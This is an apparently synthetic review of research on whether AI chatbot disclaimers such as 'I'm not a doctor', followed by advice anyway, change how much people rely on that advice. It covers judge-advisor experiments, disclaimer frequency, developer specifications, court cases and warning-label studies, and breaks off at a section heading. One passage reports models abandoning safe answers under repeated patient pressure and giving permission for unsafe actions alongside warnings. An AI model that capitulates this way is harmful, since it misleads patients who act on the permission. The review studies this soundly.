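# How disclaimers followed by an answer affect the weight people give to AI advice

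## What the pattern is and how its effect is measured

AI chatbots often say that they are not qualified to advise, or that they may be mistaken, and then give advice anyway. Suppose a person writes that they woke with a stiff neck after sleeping on a friend's sofa and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that it is not a doctor and cannot give medical advice. It then recommends a warm towel on the neck for fifteen minutes, slow turns of the head every hour or so and a thinner pillow that night, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week.

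People may not take the opening literally, which would mean disregarding most of what comes after it. They may follow the advice a little less than they would have without the opening, exactly as much, or even more, because a speaker who admits a limit can seem honest. Psychologists and computer scientists test these possibilities by showing people the same answer with and without a caveat and comparing what they do. Few experiments use the exact pattern in the stiff-neck reply. Most of the evidence comes from related warnings, such as banners above a chat window, fact-check tags on social media posts and statements in which a human adviser admits a conflict of interest. Results for one kind of warning may not hold for another.

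### Kinds of caveat

A caveat is any statement that limits the authority or reliability of the answer it accompanies. Readers could learn different things from different kinds of caveat.

| Kind | Example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Competence disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor" | The speaker lacks a qualification |
| Referral | "See a physiotherapist if it persists" | What to do next |
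| General error warning | "This chatbot can make mistakes", under every answer | The system is fallible |
| Uncertainty statement | "I'm not sure, but this sounds like a strained muscle" | This particular answer may be wrong |
| Stated refusal followed by an answer | "I can't help with medical questions", and then help | On its face, that no help is coming |
| Identity label | "You are chatting with an AI" | What the speaker is |
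| Intent disclosure | "This assistant has instructions to change your mind" | What the system is meant to achieve |

A competence disclaimer is about the chatbot, and it was already true before the person asked the question. An uncertainty statement is about one answer, so it could help a reader tell which answers are less reliable, provided that the chatbot expresses doubt about those answers. A referral need not be about the chatbot, since a leaflet written by a doctor might end with the same words.

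Real replies mix these kinds. The stiff-neck reply contains a competence disclaimer, a stated refusal and a referral, and an experiment that adds or removes all of them together cannot show which one mattered. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental health recommendations of 41 language models, counted referrals and competence disclaimers separately. Pairs of human coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply contained a competence disclaimer but only 77% of the time on whether it contained a referral, so even that sorting takes some judgement. Some wordings are hard to classify. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a reminder to verify the answer because the chatbot might lack information about the user's situation. The reminder is in the first person and reads like a remark about the particular answer, but the same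 sentence appeared under every answer, which makes it a general error warning.

The pattern also differs from a real refusal, which leaves the person with no advice to follow. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, for example, the model Claude Fable 5 twice declined to score a list of psychiatric medications for a case of panic disorder, and two more attempts also produced no scores. An answer with fewer specifics is a separate case, and may contain no refusal at all. In the same audit, models gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotics to clinicians, but in 4 of 82 mentions to patients and relatives. People may follow a vaguer answer less because it contains less to follow, so an experiment on caveats has to hold the answer itself constant.

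### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again, and may revise the first answer. Researchers compare the two answers to see how far the advice moved the judge. To study a caveat, they randomly assign participants to see the advice with or without it, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the caveat.

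Bo and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with 400 people. The participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans a glass jar held. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some good and some bad, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers at each stage. One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with the reminder to verify, and each of the remaining groups saw it with a different modification.

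For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, a chatbot suggests 160, and the participant settles on 130. The participant has moved 30 of a possible 60 beans towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Another participant also guesses 100 but sees the same advice with a caveat and settles on 120, which gives a weight of 20/60, or 0.33. If these were the averages for two groups, the caveat would have cut the influence of the advice by a third. Average weights in such experiments, most of which use human advisers, tend to be between 0.3 and 0.4,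 since people usually favour their own first estimate over someone else's.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then tiny. One participant in the jar experiment began at 600, saw advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded values below −5 or above 5.

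The same average weight can also result from quite different behaviours. In the jar task, weights clustered towards the two ends because many people either kept their own number or took the chatbot's. A fall in the average from 0.5 to 0.33 might therefore mean that everyone moved a bit less, or that one person in six switched from adopting the advice to ignoring it. When a question has only two possible answers, people can't move part of the way, so the average weight is the share of people who changed sides.

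It is less clear how well the design matches ordinary use of a chatbot. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first makes people think, and someone with a stiff neck may have no view before asking. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a conversation has no single moment of decision, and that people can accept one part of a reply while rejecting another. For example, a person might use the warm towel as advised but keep the thick pillow, and no standard formula measures that kind of partial acceptance.

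### When less influence is better

A lower weight of advice can make a person's final estimate more or less accurate. If the jar in the example holds 110 beans, the participant who saw the caveat finished closer to the truth, at 120 instead of 130. If it holds 160, that participant finished further from the truth. Researchers therefore distinguish between overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). They use the term appropriate reliance when a person avoids both.

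People can fall far short of that standard. On the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, among participants who saw no caveat and whose first answer differed from the chatbot's, 66% switched when the advice was right and 56% switched when it was wrong. A caveat that lowered both figures by the same amount would make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both sorts of advice.

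### Other measures and why they disagree

Many studies do not use weight of advice, either because the question has no numerical answer or because the researchers are interested in something else. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI advice and found little consensus on how to measure it.

Change of answer, also called the switch fraction, is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Agreement is the share in which the final answer matches the advice. Agreement is easier to collect because it doesn't require a first answer, but it also counts people who would have given the advised answer anyway. Neither measure separates underreliance from overreliance unless researchers also record whether the advice was correct. With that record, they can calculate agreement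 separately for correct and incorrect advice, which gives a rough picture of both.

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, typically by asking people how reliable or competent the chatbot seemed. For opinions and personal matters, where no answer is correct, they may measure attitude change by comparing people's views on a rating scale before and after they read the text, or by comparing readers' views with those of people who did not read it.

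The same caveat can affect these measures differently. Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is an action that, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note, also depends on things like saving time and effort. A person can think poorly of a chatbot and still follow its advice to use a towel, because the towel costs nothing and no doctor is available on a Sunday. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis observe that people may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. Their rating is then a poor guide to whether they would follow advice they disliked.

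Measures of behaviour can also disagree with one another, because researchers have to decide how much movement towards the advice counts as reliance. In the jar task, 79.7% of answers showed reliance if any real movement counted, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely. In the example with 100 and 160 beans, the caveat lowered the final estimate from 130 to 120. A study would record no effect if it counted any movement as reliance, because both people moved, or if it counted only full adoption, because neither went that far.

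Asking people directly whether a caveat affected them is the weakest method. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion of short advisory texts. Texts with a disclaimer in bold type had the highest average, 3.40. Texts with no disclaimer still averaged 3.12, so the ratings cannot have mostly measured the disclaimer's influence.

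### Statistical terms

A standardised effect, written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores (their standard deviation). It allows comparisons between studies that use different scales. If the average weight of advice fell from 0.50 to 0.33 and individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.4, d would be about −0.4.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. When its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate the interval produces ranges that contain the true effect 95% of the time.

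Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results, so that they cannot choose whichever analysis came out best. They can also state in the plan how large an effect would matter. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set d = 0.15 in its plan as the smallest effect of interest. With the spread in the example above, that would be a fall in the weight of advice from 0.50 to 0.44.

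A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, because the same data may fit many other effects about as well as they fit zero (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). The width of the confidence interval shows how much a study has ruled out. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, also used weight of advice in a trial with medical students. The interval was compatible with a warning that halved the odds of a changed diagnosis and with one that more than doubled them. Only a narrow interval around zero is good evidence that a caveat does almost nothing. A review of 55 studies found persistent errors in interpreting such results, even among researchers, clinicians and people who teach statistical methods (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values,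 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*).

### Four views

Researchers and designers who think caveats work as intended expect them to make people give an answer less weight. Sceptics think caveats change almost nothing, because people stop noticing familiar warnings or judge the answer on its content. Others argue that a caveat can make the answer more convincing, because a speaker who admits a limit seems honest and careful. A fourth view, drawn from research on conflicts of interest, is that disclosure makes advisers bolder, because someone who has given a warning feels freer to give advice they would otherwise have softened or held back.

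More than one of these could be true at once. A competence disclaimer might have no effect where an uncertainty statement has a substantial one, and an adviser's added boldness could cancel out a reader's added caution.

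## How often chatbots add a caveat and then answer, and why

Most chatbot replies to health questions include a referral, but far fewer include a disclaimer about the chatbot's competence. Published figures for caveats in health advice range from about 1% to 99% of replies, largely because researchers count different things. Researchers also tend to query the models directly, without the instructions and on-screen notices that companies add to their consumer products, so the figures reflect what models write by default, which may differ from what people see.

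### Counts of caveats in health advice

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 health questions, three times each. The questions came from common web searches about symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The researchers counted only explicit disclaimers about the model's competence, not referrals. The share of replies with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

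The low rate in 2025 is better supported than the year-by-year path of that decline. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a competence disclaimer in 57.2% of replies. If the 2024 figure is a simple average across models, as the 2023 and 2025 figures are, the other eight models averaged little more than 1%. So most models almost never gave these disclaimers a year before the overall figure dropped below 1%. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never gave one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 1.8% of replies and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

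Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of replies about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, still attached disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. Even if the other three models had added none, a simple average for the year would be about 10%.

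For text questions, the disclaimers were not most common where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of replies about mental health but in only 0.3% of replies about drug safety and interactions. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication.

A broader definition gives almost the opposite picture. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used 227 real patient queries from online consultation sites, which four models answered in July 2025. GPT-4o then rated the 908 replies on a scale with five steps:

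1. no caveat
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse
4. plain advice to see a doctor
5. urgent advice to see a doctor

On this scale, 97% of replies advised seeing a professional, and more urgent cases drew more urgent advice. But the scale records only the highest step a reply reaches, so a reply that opens with "I'm not a doctor" and ends with "make an appointment" gets a 4, the same as one that only recommends the appointment. The results therefore can't show how many replies contained a competence disclaimer.

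Both studies included Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers, as they defined them, in its replies, while Reis reports that 89% of its replies were rated as containing plain or urgent advice to see a doctor. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the questions. Reis selected people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them, and a referral suits them better than it suits someone who types a general query into a search engine.

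Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models and used a language model to sort the 35,055 replies. It identified a referral in 85% of them and a competence disclaimer in 11%. Human coders who checked a sample found referrals in only 74%, so the 85% may be somewhat high.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Health questions from web searches | Competence disclaimer | 0.97% |
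| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health cases | Competence disclaimer | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health cases | Referral | 85% |
| Reis | Patients' undiagnosed symptoms | Referral | 97% |

The 11% is an average over very different models. Twenty-one of the 41 included a competence disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. A later model from the same developer, Qwen 3.8 Max, included one in 4% or less, whoever was asking. Google's models show a similar drop, from 62% of replies to patients for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Grok 4.5 included one in 50% of replies to patients, while Grok 3 included none in the earlier study. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation, so the decline between 2022 and 2025 doesn't seem to have continued steadily. Someone who uses several chatbots may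 see a disclaimer in nearly every reply from one and almost never from another, which could affect how they read the replies without one.

How often models add a caveat also depends on who is asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. Models added a referral to 95% of replies to patients and relatives but to 66% of replies to clinicians. They added competence disclaimers to 14% of replies to patients and relatives and 6% of replies to clinicians. The clinician versions always named the diagnosis, and most of the others did not, which may explain part of the difference.

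These caveats rarely replaced advice. Replies in the audit named an average of about 14 treatments or other resources. Sometimes the referral was part of the advice. When models mentioned the drug lisdexamfetamine for binge-eating disorder, they also referred to a prescriber in 191 of 265 mentions to patients and relatives, compared with 57 of 240 mentions to clinicians. A patient can read such a sentence as a warning or as an instruction on how to get the drug. None of the three studies counted how often a reply states a refusal and then helps anyway.

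### Warnings that come with permission

A reply can also contain a suitable warning and still support something unsafe. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 scripted dialogues to test how far models give way to patients who push for an unsafe answer. In each dialogue, the patient holds a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics will help with a viral infection, and has five turns. The patient first asks about the belief, then appeals to personal experience, to what friends and family think, and to articles or videos, and finally demands that the model agree.

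Joy and Farhan ran the dialogues on 20 model configurations under four different sets of instructions, which produced 240,000 replies. Another language model labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The share of unsafe replies rose from 5.9% for first replies to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience, and to 75.7% after the final demand. Most models could evidently give the safe answer, since they usually began with it.

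Many of the unsafe replies mentioned a risk or recommended seeing a doctor, but then gave the patient a way to go ahead, for instance by describing when the action would be acceptable, what to watch for or how to reason about the dose. If a patient wanted to take two cold remedies that both contain paracetamol, such a reply might correctly warn about liver damage and then explain how to space the doses, which gives the patient a plan for taking both.

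Joy and Farhan count a reply as unsafe if it supports the patient's mistaken belief, whatever warnings it also contains. That makes sense in a safety test, because the patient could act on the permission. But the headline figures therefore do not separate a bare endorsement from a heavily qualified one, which might well make a patient hesitate. Flathers and colleagues made a similar choice in their audit. If a reply recommended a treatment for one purpose and discouraged it for another, they did not count the treatment as advised against, partly because a person skimming the reply might notice only the recommendation. Both rules rest on a guess about how people read caveats, and neither study showed the replies to patients.

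After the patient cited friends and family, the share of unsafe replies fell to 39.0%, but the share of ambiguous replies rose to 46.3%. These ambiguous replies often acknowledged a risk without clearly telling the patient that the belief was wrong. Joy and Farhan argue that a patient could take an ambiguous reply as permission too.

The results apply more to small and openly available models than to the leading commercial ones. Eighteen of the 20 configurations were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, MedGemma, Llama, Phi, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The other two were GPT-5.4-Mini, which had the lowest rate of unsafe replies (21.9%), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had one of the highest (66.1%). Joy and Farhan left out other closed models because of cost and limited access, so the test included no Claude, Gemini or Grok model. The patient's lines were also fixed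 in advance, whereas a real patient might drop the subject after a clear warning.

### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described how the company's models should behave. On medical, legal and financial questions, the model was to give useful information without giving regulated advice, suggest a professional where appropriate and keep any disclaimer short. The document also discouraged excessive hedging and reminders that the model is an AI.

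One reason OpenAI gave for caution is that models make mistakes, such as stating a wrong dose. It expected these mistakes to do less damage if the model expressed uncertainty and gave people the information they needed to decide for themselves. OpenAI also listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Readers may find it hard to tell information from regulated advice. For example, someone with a stiff neck who reads that a warm towel often helps will probably take that as advice.

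In October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version with one built around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the new version, models should be truthful about their uncertainty and follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that gives a reason for warning people without refusing them. The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision the person has made.

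Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an over-cautious model, along with refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and moralising when nobody asked. The reason given is that not helping has real downsides. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from care instead of defensive caution. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

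Under the same document, Claude should convey how confident it is, which means stating uncertainty where the doubt is real. It should also be open about declining a task, and not present a deliberately weakened answer as a full one. By that standard, if Claude says it is declining to answer, it should actually decline.

The audit by Flathers and colleagues fits these documents fairly well. In replies to patients and relatives, each of the nine Claude models included a competence disclaimer at most 5% of the time, and each OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards at most 1%. Each of these models still added a referral to at least 86% of its replies to these groups. The audit can't show that the written rules caused this, and many other developers' models behaved the same way.

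### Legal motives

Companies also have legal reasons to attach caveats. OpenAI's terms prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, said the company intends to shift as much responsibility as it can to the user. But OpenAI denied rumours in 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical or legal questions. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for a professional but could still help people understand such topics.

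Reis takes the frequency of caveats as a sign that developers are aware of their liability. That can't be the whole explanation, because competence disclaimers became rarer between 2022 and 2025, and there is no obvious reason to think the legal risk shrank. Companies may have concluded that terms of use and a fixed notice on the screen protect them about as well as a disclaimer in every reply, and that answers are better without one.

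At least one court has given such warnings weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and it falsely said the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

In that ruling, the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because of the warnings. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the link to the complaint and that the case was too recent for its training data, and then produced a summary anyway. OpenAI also gave users a general warning that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. When the court considered whether OpenAI had been at fault, it treated OpenAI's warnings to users, along with its efforts to reduce errors, as evidence of reasonable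 care.

But the court also had other reasons for its ruling. The journalist had material about the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters also could not show any damage that the law would compensate. The case therefore provides little evidence that warnings protect a reader who has no other reason for doubt. The judge applied the legal standard of a "reasonable reader", and nobody in the case measured how ordinary users respond to the warnings.

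In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about incorrect advice from the airline's website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

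The airline's chatbot did not warn that its answer about the fare might be wrong, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that a caveat would have protected the airline. Moffatt was a customer who relied on a company's account of its own policy and lost money, while Walters was a third party complaining about a statement that its only reader did not believe. The tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts. Together the cases give companies a reason to add warnings, but they do not show how much a warning would help when a customer has followed bad advice.

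### Notices that the law requires

The main legal duties so far concern labels that identify AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people are clearly told, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This isn't required where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it probably is to someone who asks a well-known chatbot about a stiff neck. Other parts of the article require labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written texts about matters of public interest. Article 50 does not require a chatbot to warn that its answer may be wrong or that it lacks a medical qualification.

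California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. An operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. By default, it must also repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to a safety warning.

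These laws are based on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine will judge its words more carefully. Researchers have tested this assumption in an experiment with an Article 50-style label. The three-hour reminder also depends on a notice keeping its effect when people see it repeatedly.

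## The case that caveats make people rely less on the answer

On the simplest view, a caveat works by giving people information about the answer. Anyone who notices, understands and believes the caveat has a reason to give the answer less weight, and proponents of this view expect most readers to do so at least a little.

How much less weight should depend on how much less accurate the caveat makes the answer seem. Suppose a person wants to combine their own guess with a chatbot's estimate, and the two have independent errors that are as likely to be high as low. The weight of advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is:

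best weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (chatbot's error)²]

If a person thinks the chatbot is about as accurate as they are, the best weight to give its advice is 0.5. Someone who guessed 100 beans and saw advice of 160 should settle on 130. If a caveat leads them to think the chatbot's typical error, measured as a standard deviation, is twice as large as their own, the best weight falls to 0.2 and they should settle on 112. If the caveat doesn't change their opinion of the chatbot, they have no reason to change the weight.

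### From the warning to the behaviour

Safety researchers have divided this process into stages. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model of how warnings affect behaviour, called the communication-human information processing model. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends the warning through a channel, such as a printed label. The person at the other end then has to get through several stages. For someone reading the stiff-neck reply, they would look like this:

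1. Attention: the reader notices "I'm not a doctor" instead of skipping to the warm towel.
2. Comprehension: the reader understands that the sentence applies to the advice below it.
3. Beliefs and attitudes: the reader accepts that this advice is less reliable because it doesn't come from a doctor.
4. Motivation: the reader thinks a mistake would matter enough to be worth some trouble.
5. Behaviour: the reader follows the advice less closely, checks it elsewhere or calls a doctor.

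Conzola and Wogalter (2001) point out in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that a warning can fail at any stage. If 80% of the people who reach each of the first four stages get past it, only about 41% go on to change what they do.

Common chatbot caveats only partly follow the wording guidelines that came out of research on the separate stages. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and instructions for avoiding the hazard. They also recommend being explicit. People see more danger in a warning that names a severe lung injury than in one that mentions getting hurt, and they are more inclined to take care. By these standards "I'm not a doctor" is weak, because readers have to work out for themselves what might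 go wrong and what to do about it. A fuller warning would be as much medical advice as the exercise it accompanies. It might say, for example, that turning the head can make a trapped nerve worse, and that anyone with a numb arm should skip the exercise and see a doctor.

Warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. This favours putting a caveat inside the reply over a notice at the edge of the screen. Where in the reply it should go is less clear, because studies of product instructions have produced conflicting results on whether a warning works better before the steps or among them.

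Product warnings are an imperfect comparison because most caveats on advice don't say how much less to rely on it. A label on a solvent can tell people to wear a mask, and an observer can see whether they do. With a caveat, even a reader who gets through every stage may not know how to comply.

### Labels on social media posts

Some of the largest experiments on warnings have tested fact-check labels, which tell readers that a social media post is false or misleading. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that these labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. Martel (2023), in a thesis that includes the review, adds that the size of the effect depends on the label, the content and the reader.

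The same two researchers then asked whether labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers. If labels worked only on people who trusted their source, this group should ignore them. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises the 21 experiments, which involved 14,133 people in the United States. Participants judged whether headlines were accurate in ten experiments and said how likely they were to share them in the other eleven. One group saw labels on most of the false headlines, and a control group saw none.

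Labels reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 people in 100 would have believed a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

The labels still worked when people distrusted them, but less well. One explanation the researchers offer is that a label prompts people to look harder at the headline and find their own reasons to doubt it. If so, a caveat could affect even a reader who dismisses it as a formality.

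Fact-check labels are probably stronger than chatbot caveats because they come from a third party and flag a problem with a particular post. The experimenters also put them only on false headlines, so any extra doubt they caused about those headlines was justified, whereas a competence disclaimer can just as easily appear above a correct answer as an incorrect one. The source of a warning may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment in which warnings from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings from news media, the public or an AI, but none of those sources was warning people about its own work, as a chatbot does.

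Labels on AI-generated images are closer to the notices that the European Union now requires. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or respond to it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

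Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A label that said only that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, and one that called the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. People evidently took the fact that an image came from AI as a reason to doubt what it showed.

People's willingness to share a post changed less than their belief in it. The identity label changed intentions to share by −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.08) and by −0.07 in the second (−0.18 to 0.04). These intervals rule out a large fall but not a small one. The other labels in the first experiment did reduce intentions to share. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people share posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment. Someone deciding whether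 to try a stretch for a stiff neck presumably cares more about whether the advice is right, so the gap between belief and action could be smaller.

The second experiment also tested labels that said both that AI had made the image and that the image could mislead people. The combined label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, but the researchers found no sign that either message strengthened the other. A reply that includes a disclaimer, an apology and a referral may likewise gain little from combining them. Some participants said in their comments that they had missed the label at first, even though they saw only one post.

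### Caveats inside AI answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the type of caveat most likely to work: uncertainty statements at the start of an answer. They recruited workers on an online platform in September 2023 and kept 404 of the 656 completed responses after applying exclusion rules set in advance.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could look things up online. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. The first group saw the answers without caveats. In the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not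 clear, but it seems". The answers were otherwise identical across the three groups. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| | No caveat | First-person caveat | Impersonal caveat | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

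Agreement rose from 58.4% when people had no AI answers to 80.9% when they saw them without caveats, an increase of 22.5 percentage points. First-person caveats reduced that increase by 6.1 points, or a little over a quarter, although only half of the answers had them.

The group that saw first-person caveats differed from the group without caveats by a statistically significant amount on all three measures, while the group that saw impersonal caveats did not differ significantly from the group without caveats on any. But when the researchers compared the two caveat groups directly, they found no significant difference on any of these measures, so the experiment provides little support for having a chatbot say "I'm not sure" rather than "It's not clear". The groups did differ in how willing they were to use the system in future, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person caveats, 3.36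 after impersonal ones and 3.25 after none.

Kim and colleagues also compared answers with and without the phrase within each group and found a different pattern. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for answers without the phrase and 70.9% for answers with it, a significant difference. In the first-person group, agreement was 79.5% without the phrase and 73.4% with it, and the difference was not significant.

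The participants' explanations fit the warning model fairly well. Of the 186 who saw caveats, 102 thought the system was unsure because it had trouble with the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability, or that its makers had forbidden it to give medical advice without a caveat. Someone who reads a caveat in either of these ways has less reason to doubt the answer. People may well read a stock phrase such as "I'm not a doctor" this way more often than they do "I'm not sure."

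*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a general error warning with more at stake, in a Canadian university course on databases. In March and April 2024, the researchers gave students a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment worth bonus marks. For a random half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer about its limitations and a reminder to check the information. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

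The tutor did badly on this question, which allowed several correct options, including "none of these". Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, even as their confidence rose. The average loss was 0.05 marks among students who saw the disclaimer and 0.14 among those who didn't, a standardised effect of about 0.27. Students who saw the disclaimer also changed fewer options, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26.

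These results are too weak to show that the disclaimer made students rely less on the tutor's bad advice, though Bo, Kumar and colleagues say they do. The p-value was 0.06 for the difference in marks and 0.19 for the number of changes, so neither result met the usual threshold of 0.05. Students who saw the disclaimer did write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22, and that difference was significant. The researchers suggest that the disclaimer may have led students to explain their questions more carefully, though no student mentioned it in the written comments.

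Both experiments used AI systems from 2023 or early 2024, and people's expectations of chatbots may have changed since. Other trials of disclaimers have found no significant effect. For example, *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, found no significant effect on how trustworthy people considered a chatbot.

### Better judgement or less use of all advice

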